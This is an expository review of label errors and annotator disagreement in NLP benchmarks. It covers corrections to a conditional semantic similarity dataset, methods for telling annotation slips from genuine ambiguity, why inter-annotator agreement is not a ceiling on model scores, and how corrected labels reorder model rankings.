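Tu and colleagues instead compare their simplest version's F1 of 0.743 with the 55% error rate and describe the F1 as significantly higher. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.71, so that version is barely better.

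At least 70% of the items that the best version flagged had a changed label, compared with 55% of all items. This minimum follows from its F1 of 0.824, since recall can't exceed 1. But Tu and colleagues tried between 1 and 20 groups and reported the number that gave the highest F1, apparently on the same items they used for testing, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic. Without any grouping, the F1 was 0.794.

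People would also still have to check many items. By the same arithmetic, the program must have flagged at least 38% of the test items. At that rate, it would flag more than 4,000 of the 11,342 training items, including some whose labels differ from the program's by only one point.

The program treats the opposite answers "No meat" and "Meat included" as similar because both contain "meat" and so have similar embeddings. Another mistake came from GPT-3.5, which answered "Two small pieces of cake" when asked about the amount of plates in a sentence about cake on a white plate. Even so, the labels derived from the program's rankings had a correlation of 0.657 with the new human labels, compared with 0.492 for the old labels. The comparison somewhat favours the program, because Tu and colleagues took the share of each label from their own annotation.

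### Correcting the training data with language models

The validation set makes up only 15% of the dataset. To correct the training items as well, *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* used language models to revise all 14,176 training and validation items.

They first had GPT-4o rewrite the conditions. Many changes only removed words such as "the" or made a condition more specific, as when "The animal." became "type of animal". Others, like changing "The setting." to "urban environment", are harder to justify because the original guidelines told workers to name an attribute, such as colour, and not its value, such as green.

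The researchers also told GPT-4o in the prompt that conditions "must accurately match human-annotated labels". If a label is wrong, this instruction could lead the model to change the condition to fit the label, which would hide the mistake. When the researchers checked 300 items, they found no condition that had become worse or whose meaning had changed significantly. But they also write that they deliberately shifted the focus of some items to make the criteria clearer.

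Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then rated the sentences under the rewritten conditions. For conditions about numbers, the prompt followed Tu and colleagues' rule, which gives a 5 if the numbers are equal and a 1 if they differ. The final label is the average of the two models' ratings and the original human rating, rounded to a whole number.

Averaging reduces an error in the original human rating but doesn't remove it. If the human rating was 5 and both model ratings were 1, the new label is 7/3, which rounds to 2. One of the paper's examples goes from 4 to 1, but averaging can't produce that change, because a 4 and two 1s average 2. That example may show a model's rating instead of the final label.

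The old and new training labels had a kappa of 0.247, so the procedure changed many labels. Like the 55%, this figure doesn't show how many old labels were wrong, especially since many of the conditions had changed too. But every new label includes the old rating as one of its three parts, which makes the two sets more alike than independent ratings would be.

To test whether the corrections helped, the researchers trained the same type of small network on different versions of the training data. They scored it on 30% of Tu and colleagues' relabelled items. They kept the human labels but rewrote the conditions for all but one comparison.

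| Training conditions | Training labels | Test conditions | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original | 0.6854 |
| Original | Original | Rewritten | 0.6968 |
| Rewritten | Original | Rewritten | 0.6939 |
| Rewritten | Corrected | Rewritten | 0.7393 |

The correlation rises by 0.054 from the first row to the last. This is 5.4 points on a scale of 100, or 7.9% of the starting value, though the researchers call it a 5.4% improvement. Rewriting the test conditions accounts for 1.1 points of the rise, with no change to the training data. Rewriting the training conditions made almost no difference (−0.3 points), and correcting the labels added 4.5 points.

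Even the 4.5 points may not all come from fixing mistakes. The corrected training labels and the test labels both follow Tu and colleagues' rule for numbers, so the network could improve just by learning that rule. Scoring it separately on items with and without number conditions would show how much this matters.

The old human ratings seem to have been worth keeping. In a separate comparison, training on the average of the two models' ratings gave a correlation of 0.722, and including the human rating raised it to 0.731. The difference is small for a test set of fewer than 900 items, but the result shows no sign that the old ratings did harm.

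### Later results on the corrected data

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PoLi-RL*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, first rewarding ratings close to the label and later also rewarding putting the items in the right order. The model reached a correlation of 0.482 on the original test set and 0.761 on held-out items from the corrected data.

Most of that gap does not come from the training method. With a few examples in its prompt and no additional training, the same model scored 0.379 on the original test set and 0.644 on the corrected items.

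Song and colleagues present 0.761 as a new best result, compared with 0.729 for a model by Tu and colleagues. But the 0.729 is for a version that processes both texts together, and Tu and colleagues' best model, which encodes them separately, scored 0.759. The remaining lead of 0.002 is too small to be meaningful, especially as the two teams probably didn't test on the same items. Song and colleagues also don't make clear whether their test labels are the human ones or the averages that include language models' ratings.

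The 2026 revision of *CASE* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025), by the researchers who corrected the training data, reports a higher correlation of 0.799 for an embedding model with 8 billion parameters, and 0.795 for a much smaller and older one. The 851 test items come from the researchers' own corrected validation set, so GPT-4o and Claude supplied two of the three ratings behind each test label, as they did for the training labels. An embedding model can therefore score higher by learning how GPT-4o and Claude rate, and the results aren't comparable with scores on Tu and colleagues' human labels.

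The original labels also remain in use. *Focusing Condition* (Cheng, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tested a new way of producing embeddings on the original dataset, reported a best correlation of 0.379, and didn't mention either correction. The original test labels have never been public, so outsiders still can't check or correct them, and both correction teams worked on the validation set instead. Published scores on "C-STS" now range from below 0.4 to about 0.8, and they can be compared only after checking which labels each paper used.

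## Telling labelling mistakes from genuine ambiguity

Comparing old labels with new ones shows where annotators disagree, but not why. One pair in the STS Benchmark consists of "Someone is grating a carrot" and "A woman is grating an orange food", with a gold label of 2.5 out of 5. If a new annotator gives the pair 4.5, there are four possible explanations:

- The annotator made a slip, such as misreading a sentence or entering the wrong number.
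- The guideline is unclear. It doesn't say whether to infer that the orange food is a carrot, and this annotator did so while others didn't.
- The item is ambiguous. An orange food could be a carrot, a sweet potato or a piece of cheese.
- The annotator has a different notion of similarity, and gives most weight to the action, which is the same in both sentences.

If an annotator made a slip, the label needs correcting. If a guideline is unclear, the benchmark's makers need to add a rule and recheck every item it affects. If the item is ambiguous, a single number leaves out information that the benchmark could report. If annotators have different notions of similarity, the makers must choose one or accept that the label depends on whom they recruit.

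The table gives the evidence one would expect in each case.

| Explanation | Second look | Repeated rating | Written reason | Shape of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Annotator withdraws the label | Usually changes | Doesn't fit the texts | One outlier |
| Unclear guideline | Annotator defends it | Usually stays the same | Relies on a rule the guideline never gave | Similar splits on similar items |
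| Ambiguous item | Annotator may accept other labels too | May change | Describes one of several readings | Wide spread or several peaks |
| Different notions of similarity | Annotator defends it | Usually stays the same | Same reading, different weights | The same people rate high or low on similar items |

### Second looks and written reasons

The most direct test is to ask annotators whether they stand by their own labels. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* with 500 pairs of statements. Four annotators decided whether the second statement in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They could choose more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each label they chose. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons without names and judged whether each reason made sense. The study counted a label as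 an error if none of the annotators who gave it still upheld their own reason.

In one pair, the first statement says a price might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says it can be as much as $5. One of the four annotators called this a contradiction because the text says cents, not dollars. This annotator later rejected that reason, although two of the other three accepted it. Two of those three had chosen "neither" because the text gives only the lowest price, and all four annotators accepted that reason.

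For another pair of texts, about Jesuits in Asia, an annotator justified a label by writing that "the speaker does not understand". This reason has nothing to do with the texts, and all four annotators rejected it, including the one who had written it. Without the written reason, the mistake would look like a difference of opinion.

When the annotators reviewed their own 1,933 labels, they upheld 1,712 (88.6%). Counting each distinct label once per pair, the 500 pairs started with 878 labels, 378 more than if each pair had only one. The review removed 129 of the 878. If every pair kept at least one label, about a third of the extra labels were errors and two-thirds survived. Ordinary data would probably contain fewer extra labels of either kind, because the researchers drew their pairs from a collection with known disagreement.

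Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 for all labels to 0.50 for the labels that annotators upheld when they reviewed their own. It reached 0.69 for labels that at least two of the annotator's three colleagues upheld, but part of this increase is automatic because the filter removes labels that others dispute. The annotators also saw their colleagues' reasons before judging their own labels, so some may have changed their minds because of a good argument rather than because they had made a mistake.

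Chew and colleagues analysed the same data in 2026 and found that annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items than on others (odds ratio 0.68, 95% interval 0.50 to 0.92). Labels differ from the consensus most often on ambiguous items, so counting every difference as a mistake would reject many labels that their annotators still defend.

Whether a label was accepted also depended on who judged it. On the model's log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 1.08 between judges and 0.13 between the people who wrote the labels. Both figures are rough because there were only four annotators, but a strict judge will evidently find more "errors" than a lenient one.

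Similarity ratings have no known right answer, so we can't measure whether a second look makes them more accurate. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) used a task with known answers: guessing the 1-to-10 rating attached to each of 908 film reviews. Crowd workers gave a rating with a short reason. In a second round, they saw an earlier rating and reason, either their own or a colleague's, and could keep or change the rating. Their mean squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00 (17.8%), though some of the gain may come from seeing a second opinion. Five language models, all now old, did worse on their second attempt, so a model that changes its rating when asked to reconsider hasn't necessarily found a mistake.

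When raters in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) re-examined their own lists of translation errors, the main benefit was that they found errors they had missed.

Labels that annotators agree on also need checking. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators labelled 1,000 Arabic posts containing anxiety-related words and agreed on 511. Two authors then checked every label against the guidelines and changed 120 of the 511 agreed labels (23.5%). On the 489 disputed posts, they sided with one annotator 164 times, with the other 245 times and with neither 80 times. They recorded no reasons for these decisions, so their data can't show how many disagreements were slips and how many came from unclear guidelines.

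### Consistency within one annotator

Another test is to have annotators label the same item again without seeing their first answer. NLP researchers seldom report doing so. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that measure annotators' agreement with themselves, over half of them about machine translation. They propose interpreting this measure alongside agreement between annotators.

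| | Annotators agree with one another | Annotators disagree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| **Each annotator repeats their answers** | Straightforward | Different but stable views |
| **Annotators change their answers** | Errors in common, or changing values | Ambiguous or difficult, or poor work |

A short calculation shows how the two measures are related. Suppose that annotator *a* answers "yes" to an item with probability *q*ₐ each time, independently of earlier answers. The chance that two answers from one person match, averaged over people, is the mean of *q*ₐ² + (1 − *q*ₐ)². For answers from two different people, the chance is *q̄*² + (1 − *q̄*)², where *q̄* is the average probability. The difference is

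$$A_{\text{within}} - A_{\text{between}} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q_a)$$

The gap between the two measures therefore shows how much people's stable views differ. Agreement between annotators can exceed consistency within annotators only by chance or because opinions have changed, so few items should have high agreement but low consistency.

Abercrombie and colleagues tested the idea on four tasks, such as detecting offensive language and judging whether one text follows from another. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 items per task, all of which earlier annotators had disagreed on, and labelled them again two weeks later. Two workers gave the same label 66.7% of the time, while a single worker repeated their own label 74.2% of the time.

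People disagreed with one another on 33.3% of comparisons and with themselves on 25.8%. By the formula, only the remaining 7.5 points, less than a quarter of the disagreement between people, reflect stable differences between them. The rest could be slips or ambiguity. An expert may also change a label for good reason. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one expert labelled the same text repeatedly, dividing it in much the same places each time but labelling the parts differently, sometimes where more than one reading was legitimate.

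The two-way table did badly in its only direct test. Two postdoctoral researchers classified each item as straightforward, ambiguous or subjective and settled their differences by discussion. Their classifications were not significantly related to the items' positions in the table (*p* = 0.26), and Abercrombie and colleagues accept that their experiments failed to validate the table. But the test was weak, because the two researchers' kappa before discussion ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks, and each item's consistency score was based on only 16 repeats, which gave it a standard error of about 11 points.

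*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (November 2026) reports both agreement between annotators and each annotator's consistency on similarity ratings. Annotators rated how similar two responses were in meaning, from 1 to 5, with an alpha of 0.329 between annotators. When they saw a pair again, they repeated their rating in 19 of 24 cases and changed it by one point in the other five. Low agreement and high consistency would put the task in the cell for different but stable views.

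The two figures are on different scales, though, because only alpha corrects for chance. It is fairer to compare how often ratings fell within one point of each other, which was 81.5% between annotators and 100% (24 out of 24) when the same annotator rated an item twice. The 95% interval for that 100% starts at about 86%, so annotators did agree with themselves more than with one another. The interval for exact repeats (19 out of 24) is much wider, from 58% to 93%.

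Even these intervals are too narrow, because the 24 repeats came from only eight people, who each rated three pairs twice. The annotators also saw each repeated pair in the same session, at least 12 items later and with the two responses swapped, so some may have remembered their first rating. Abercrombie and colleagues review two earlier studies which found that annotators become less consistent as the time between ratings grows.

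Consistency also can't show whether annotators disagree because they have different notions of similarity or because the guideline is unclear, since people can interpret a vague instruction in their own way and stick to it. The guidelines told annotators to compare the responses' main points, recommendations and information, which lets annotators weight these differently. In one pair, both responses explain that a linear graph is a path, but one also says that every point on the path has two connections, which contradicts its own example. The three annotators rated the pair's similarity in meaning 4, 3 and 2. Someone comparing the general idea could reasonably choose 4, and someone comparing the definitions could choose 2.

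### The shape of the ratings

When an item has many ratings, their shape is also informative. Wang and colleagues give three sets of five ratings that all average 3.0.

| Ratings | Standard deviation | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | No disagreement |
| 1, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 1.00 | One person made a slip |
| 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 0.89 | Two readings of the item |

The last two sets have similar standard deviations but quite different shapes, so publishing only averages and standard deviations would hide the difference.

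The fifteen NLP researchers who rated the pair about the canoe also rated the pair about the carrot. Their carrot ratings run from 0.5 to 4.5, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Nine are 2.5 or lower and six are 3.0 or higher, as one might expect if some raters assumed the orange food was a carrot and others did not. The smooth curves that Wang and colleagues drew through the ratings have two peaks for the carrot pair and three for the canoe pair. But fifteen ratings can form peaks by chance, and the published data don't include the raters' reasons.

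To study such cases on a larger scale, Wang and colleagues built USTS, a corpus of 14,951 Chinese sentence pairs with about 150,000 ratings. They looked for pairs that people would rate differently, drawing on TED talks, sentences on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and pairs that share many words but are not paraphrases. Four trained professional annotators rated every pair from 0 to 5. Their ratings had a standard deviation above 0.5 on 6,051 pairs (40%), and 15 more people rated each of these.

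In a trial with 200 pairs, the standard deviation of ratings on the disputed pairs stayed high as the number of annotators grew. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the pairs' inherent ambiguity. But the standard deviation would also stay high if the annotators were careless, because more ratings make the average more precise without making the individual ratings more alike.

The two rounds of annotation suggest that chance explains some of the disagreement. On the 6,051 disputed pairs, the average standard deviation was 0.76 among the first four annotators and 0.42 among the 15 new ones. The second figure is below the 0.5 threshold used to select the pairs. With only four ratings, one mistaken rating is enough to make a pair look disputed. The new annotators may also have been more alike. Still, 87% of these pairs had a second-round standard deviation above 0.27, the average for undisputed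 pairs, so most of them seem harder to agree on.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether one bell curve or a mixture of several better fits the ratings of a disputed pair. They fitted both models to 4,051 of the disputed pairs and compared them on the other 2,000, where the mixture fitted better for 83% of pairs.

For 88.6% of the pairs, only one curve in the mixture had substantial weight, so it doesn't follow that 83% of the pairs divided people into camps. Another 11.3% had a second curve with a weight of at least 0.2, and three pairs had a third. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither a single number nor a single bell curve is adequate for disputed pairs, but they still use one bell curve for every pair in the corpus. Their results support rejecting the single number, since it omits the spread. The evidence against a single curve is strong for only about one disputed pair in nine.

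Two peaks in an item's ratings suggest that annotators fall into two groups, but the groups could reflect two readings of a sentence or two notions of similarity. To tell which, a researcher has to compare each person's ratings across many items. If the same people always give the higher ratings when two sentences share an action, they probably have a different notion of similarity from the others. If the members of each group change from item to item, ambiguity in the sentences is the more likely explanation.

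Wording also affects how much annotators disagree. After professional translators helped put 200 of the pairs into English, native English speakers disagreed more about them than Chinese speakers had about the originals. Ratings collected in one language may therefore be an inaccurate measure of how much people disagree in another.

### Models that predict disagreement

If disagreement comes from the texts, a model might be able to predict it. Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of model that give an uncertainty estimate with each score. One makes repeated predictions with random parts of its network switched off, and the other estimates a mean and a variance directly.

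On the disputed pairs, the best versions of the two models reached correlations of 0.84 and 0.68 with the average human ratings. But their uncertainty correlated with the standard deviation of those ratings at only 0.24 and −0.05 on the disputed pairs, and 0.13 and −0.07 on the undisputed pairs. The models had learned only from average ratings, so they had no examples of how much people disagree. Testing the two groups of pairs separately also lowers the correlations, because disagreement varies less within each group.

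Benito-Santos and Ghajari (2025), in *Beyond Averages*, trained a model on the individual ratings themselves. They found the original crowd ratings behind the English SemEval-2015 similarity task, which cover 7,890 sentence pairs, and named the set Soft-STS-15. They compared four versions of the language model RoBERTa-large:

- The baseline learned from the averages in the STS Benchmark.
- The "hard" model learned from the averages of the 2015 ratings.
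- The "soft" model learned from the individual 2015 ratings and predicts a probability for each point from 0 to 5.
- The calibrated soft model is the same model with an added step that makes its predictions more or less spread out.

They scored the predicted distributions by earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another:

$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_T \sum_{j,k} \Delta_{jk}\,T_{jk}$$

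Here *T*ⱼₖ is the share of ratings to move between points *j* and *k*, and Δⱼₖ is the distance between them. If half the annotators choose 1 and half choose 3, while a model predicts that everyone will choose 2, each half has to move by one point, so the distance is 1. A prediction that everyone will choose 5 would give a distance of 3, since one half has to move by four points and the other by two. Benito-Santos and Ghajari replaced these ordinary distances between points with distances based on how often annotators chose the labels in between, so moving past a common label counts as a longer distance.

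In the table, lower is better except in the last column.

| Model | Distance from human ratings | Same, most disputed third | Error in the mean, most disputed third | Rank correlation, Soft-STS-15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0335 | 0.0493 | 0.136 | 0.922 |
| Hard | 0.0311 | 0.0481 | 0.133 | 0.943 |
| Soft | 0.0342 | 0.0564 | 0.135 | 0.938 |
| Calibrated soft | 0.0296 | 0.0486 | 0.112 | 0.951 |

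The calibrated soft model has the smallest overall distance, 12% below the baseline's. On the most disputed pairs, it predicts the distribution no better than the hard model does, but it is clearly better at predicting the mean.

Even that advantage may not carry over to new pairs. The calibration uses a different setting for each combination of a pair's most common human label and its level of disagreement, and both come from human ratings of the test pair. Benito-Santos and Ghajari acknowledge that the level of disagreement would be unknown for a new pair and suggest training another model to predict it. The hard model used the same information to turn its single number into a distribution. The uncalibrated soft model used only the text, and its distance was the largest of the four. Neither study therefore shows that a model can reliably tell from the text alone how much people will disagree.

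### Resolving disagreement or keeping it

Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021), in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, argue that disagreement usually means the researchers designed or described the task badly. Two things are similar only by some standard, so annotators who use different standards will disagree. If the labels are to serve as ground truth, the researchers should specify the standard, and annotators should discuss each conflict until they all agree. Oortwijn and colleagues make an exception for studies that set out to collect different viewpoints.

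In one project, annotators answered questions about articles on the history of philosophy. Kappa was about 0.71 before discussion. The team then traced every disagreement to a cause.

| Cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| An annotator had scored equivalent cases differently | 62% |
| Unclear task or guidelines | 21% |
| Differences in expertise | 10% |
| Simple mistakes | 7% |

Kappa was only about 0.45 on two questions about "wide-scope" historical claims. The team hadn't defined "wide-scope" beforehand. They found no cases where people understood the task the same way but interpreted the text differently.

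These results support defining terms early, but they are weaker evidence that real ambiguity is rare. The annotators identified the causes of their disagreements themselves, in discussions meant to end in agreement. Such discussions can produce a kappa of 1 even if some annotators merely gave in. Oortwijn and colleagues do allow for some ambiguity, recommending an "ambiguous" label so that nobody has to make an arbitrary choice.

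Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues for keeping much of the disagreement. Plank prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all be right. Plank counts slips of attention as errors, but considers differences legitimate if the text is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure or several answers are correct. A majority vote discards these differences, and removing disputed items wastes data, so Plank urges researchers to publish each annotator's labels, at least for part of a dataset.

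Plank concedes that separating errors from meaningful variation is an unsolved problem. *VariErr NLI*, which Plank co-wrote, tries to solve it, and its results give each side some support. Even among pairs chosen for disagreement, annotators rejected about a third of their own extra labels as errors when they reviewed them, but they confirmed the rest.

The case for consensus is strongest when annotators disagree because the instructions lack a rule, as with the condition "the table" in the conditional similarity dataset. Recording how different people filled that gap doesn't help the benchmark's readers. Clearer instructions resolved some, but not all, of the disagreement among Nakamura and colleagues' coders of political texts.

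Variation in labels is most worth keeping when annotators understand the task and can defend different answers. This is probably true of some story triples in SemEval-2026 Task 4, where annotators chose for themselves how to weight plot, outcome and theme. The carrot pair may be another example. A rule against inference would make the ratings more alike, but many readers would still picture a carrot.

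If annotators were told to give more weight to who carries whom than to who is present, their ratings of the canoe pair would probably mostly fall close together. That would improve a benchmark meant to test whether a model detects swapped roles. But if the benchmark is supposed to reflect how similar people ordinarily find two sentences, the rule would replace their judgment with the guideline writer's, making the labels more reliable but less valid.

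## What unreliable labels do to model scores and rankings

When a gold label is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses credit, and a model that makes the same error can gain it. The effect on a comparison between models depends on which models share the labels' errors.

Suppose a benchmark has yes-or-no paraphrase labels for 1,000 pairs, and 100 of the labels are wrong. Model A answers 96% of the pairs correctly and model B 90%. If the label errors are random, A should score 86.8% and B 82.0%, so A's lead shrinks from 6 points to 4.8. In general, a share *e* of random errors multiplies the lead by 1 − 2*e*. The order stays the same on average, but if two models answer only a few pairs differently, random errors among those pairs can reverse it.

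Now suppose the wrong labels have a common cause. The annotators tended to call two sentences paraphrases if the sentences shared most of their words, and model B has learned to do the same.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on the 900 correct labels | 880 | 860 |
| Matches on the 100 wrong labels | 20 | 60 |
| Score on the old labels | 90% | 92% |
| Score on the corrected labels | 96% | 90% |

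On the old labels, B leads by 2 points because 60 of its wrong answers count as correct, compared with only 20 of A's. Adding more pairs of the same kind would make B's false lead look more certain.

### Agreement as a ceiling

If noisy labels lower every score, researchers need to know the highest score a model can reach. Many have assumed that this limit is the agreement between two annotators. Hill and colleagues described this as common practice in NLP and used it to argue for SimLex-999. Models had already reached the limit on older word-pair sets. On one set of 65 pairs, a model had a correlation of 0.86 with the labels, while the reported agreement was 0.85. By that standard, similarity was almost a solved problem, but Hill and colleagues doubted this because nobody could yet generate a reliable dictionary or thesaurus automatically. On SimLex-999, the best model they tested reached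 0.414 and agreement was 0.67, so they saw plenty of room for improvement.

*Improving Reliability of Word Similarity Evaluation by Redesigning Annotation Task* (2016) similarly observed that models had reached the agreement "ceiling" on most datasets, although a simple manual check would suggest that they were still worse than people. Embeddings have also scored above the agreement figure for the Stanford Rare Word dataset, and models have since passed the SimLex-999 agreement figure of 0.67. GPT-4 did so in Trott's test, and word representations taken from a language model reached 0.771 in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025).

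Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to show why this is possible. Each simulated item has a single number *x*, and two annotators independently label it "yes" with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Two annotators each label half of 1,000 training items, and both label all 100 test items. A simple model trained on the training labels then labels the test items. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 against the annotators is 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other is 0.58. The corresponding kappas are about 0.35 and 0.16.

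The model agrees with annotators more often than they agree with each other because it always gives the more likely answer. If annotators label an item "yes" 70% of the time, two of them agree on it with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, but a model that always outputs "yes" agrees with either of them 70% of the time. Agreement between two annotators is reduced by the random variation in both their labels, rather than in just one annotator's labels as when comparing with the model.

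In a second set of simulations, Richie and colleagues gave the annotators different thresholds for saying "yes", varied how consistent their answers were, and hid from the model a second variable that the annotators used. The model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other in 46 of the 54 combinations. Different thresholds increased this advantage because the model learned a compromise between them. The model did worse mostly when the hidden variable strongly affected the annotators' answers or when the researchers made the model's own answers random.

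These simulated models are much simpler than real ones, and they learn from the same two people who label the test items. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that agreement between annotators limits model scores. Richie and colleagues also cite a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen that found 20 real systems in six papers that scored above this agreement.

The proper limit on a model's score is the score it would get if its predictions matched what annotators would say on average. For yes-or-no labels from single annotators, the limit is the average over items of the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that an annotator says yes. For averaged ratings, it is the square root of the labels' reliability, by the attenuation formula. SimLex-999 averages about 50 ratings per pair, so with an agreement of 0.67 between raters the limit is above 0.99. On WordSim-353,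 where the averaged labels have a reliability of 0.95, it is about 0.97. The model that had reached 0.71 on WordSim-353 was still well below that limit.

Richie and colleagues conclude that researchers could have kept using the older datasets and had less need to pay for SimLex-999. That is fair as far as reliability goes, but Hill and colleagues had also objected that WordSim-353 measures association rather than similarity. They had 100 new people rate its pairs under the SimLex-999 instructions, and the new averages had a correlation of 0.76 with the old labels. A model that reproduced the new similarity ratings perfectly would therefore score only 0.76 on WordSim-353. For a researcher interested in similarity, a score of 0.71 was close to the highest that the old labels could usefully measure, because of their limited validity as similarity ratings rather than disagreement between raters.

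### Scores before and after correction

Philippov and colleagues corrected the word-sense benchmark in 2026, and their results are the clearest recent measurement of how label errors affect a ranking. They scored each system's unchanged answers against three versions of the labels for the same 4,861 items, so any change in a score comes from the labels. SANDWiCH and ConSeC are specialised systems trained on text with labelled word senses. The last row is a baseline that always picks a word's most frequent sense.

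| Percentage correct | Original labels | 2022 revision | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| Most frequent sense | 58.9 | 61.3 | 61.6 |

A different system leads on each version of the labels. On the original labels, SANDWiCH is slightly ahead of the three language models, but on the newest it trails them by about ten points. The last revision changed 190 of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. None of the differences between the three language models is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so their order remains unsettled.

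The specialised systems may have gained so little partly because they had themselves learned from flawed labels. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel SemCor, the main training corpus for such systems, which changed 21% of its labels. They then retrained an older system, BEM, on the new labels and changed nothing else. Its score rose by 3.4 points on the original test labels, 6.2 on the 2022 revision and 7.9 on the 2026 revision. The last figure may be too high because GPT-5.5 also helped choose which test labels to review. Even without that figure, the original test labels hid almost half of the improvement measured on the 2022 revision.

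The gains were mostly on words used in a sense other than the first listed in WordNet. Systems trained on the old labels had apparently learned to choose the first sense too often.

Label correction has also raised scores on the conditional similarity dataset, but it doesn't always change rankings. Philippov and colleagues cite *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) as evidence that label errors can reorder models. That paper estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten test sets of images, text and audio. On the two image sets whose rankings it examined, correcting the labels did not change the order of the models. The order changed only when the researchers artificially raised the share of mislabelled items. Larger models had matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, so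 they lost more from the corrections.

Northcutt and colleagues also counted many disputed items as errors. Five crowd workers checked each suspicious label, and it counted as wrong if fewer than three supported it. Of the 725 "errors" in a set of film reviews, 552 had no majority for any answer. Those reviews may express mixed opinions, and replacing one label with the other wouldn't help.

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) re-annotated 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that was then a standard measure of language models. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, they estimated that 6.49% of all the questions had errors, such as unclear wording or wrong answers. In the virology sample, 57% had errors. When they dropped the faulty virology questions, one version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to 1st.

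The jump from 16th to 1st overstates the change, because the 16th place is in a long public ranking and the 1st is among only ten models. By the original scores, Llama was 8th of those ten. Gema and colleagues do show that the old virology scores were badly wrong, but the new ones are based on only the 43 questions that were left. Llama shared first place with three other models at 93%, or 40 right answers, and the models in fifth place had 39.

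Nahum and colleagues (2025) used ensembles of language models to flag likely label errors and found that human corrections changed the models' reported performance.

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports a larger reshuffle on BIRD, a benchmark in which systems turn questions into database queries. SQL experts found errors in 52.8% of the items in a 498-item subset. Jin and Zhu also drew 100 random items from the full development set, corrected them and tested 16 systems on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from 7th place to 1st. Other systems moved by up to nine places, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32.

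The random sample was fairly representative, since the systems' ranking on its uncorrected items correlated at 0.85 with their ranking on the full set. But with 100 items, each score has a standard error of four to five points, so chance probably explains some of the movement. Jin and Zhu corrected questions and background information as well as answers, which changed some of the tasks themselves.

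### Using models to find wrong labels

Most of these projects used models to decide which labels to check, a method that works better as models improve. Suppose that 5% of yes-or-no labels are wrong and that a model is right on 95% of items, whether or not the label is correct. The model will disagree with the label on 4.75% of items because the label is wrong and on another 4.75% because the model is wrong. Half of the labels it disagrees with are therefore errors, ten times the rate in the whole benchmark. If the model were right on only 80% of items, about 17% of those labels would be errors. In the work of Northcutt and colleagues, people confirmed that 51% of the flagged labels were wrong on average.

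Requiring many models to fail on an item makes a search for wrong labels more precise, but it finds fewer of them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that 61% of the images that all 66 of its classifiers got wrong were mislabeled, compared with 11.1% of all images. But the images that all 66 got wrong were only 3.8% of the total, so they contained only about 21% of the wrong labels (0.61 × 3.8/11.1).

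A benchmark that keeps only the items models fail will collect wrong labels for the same reason. ImageNet-Hard, a set of images chosen this way, has no correct label for 32% of the images it took from ImageNet.

Checking only the labels that differ from a model's answers also favours that model. In another invented benchmark of 1,000 yes-or-no items, 100 labels are wrong. Models X and Y both answer the other 900 items correctly. On the 100 items with wrong labels, each model answers 60 correctly and matches the wrong label on 40, but X's mistakes are unrelated to Y's. Annotators then review and correct every label that differs from X's answer.

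| Credit on the 100 items | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Old labels | 40 | 40 |
| After correcting the 60 labels X disputes | 100 | 52 |
| After correcting all 100 labels | 60 | 60 |

X gets credit for its 60 right answers and also for its 40 mistakes, because nobody reviewed the labels on those items. Y is just as accurate but gets credit for 48 fewer items, which puts it 4.8 points behind X on the whole benchmark.

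A control sample corrects for this. The researchers draw random items from the 940 that X didn't dispute and mix them with the disputed ones, so that the annotators can't tell which labels X disputed. With 235 control items, they should find about ten wrong labels, each representing four among the 940. X matches all ten, so its estimated credit falls by 40. Y matches four of them and has the right answer to the other six, so it loses 16 and gains 24, which brings both estimates to 60.

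In practice, the estimates would have a margin of error. Alt and colleagues (2020) included such a control sample when they used model disagreement to choose which examples to re-annotate in TACRED, a dataset of relations between people, organisations and other entities.

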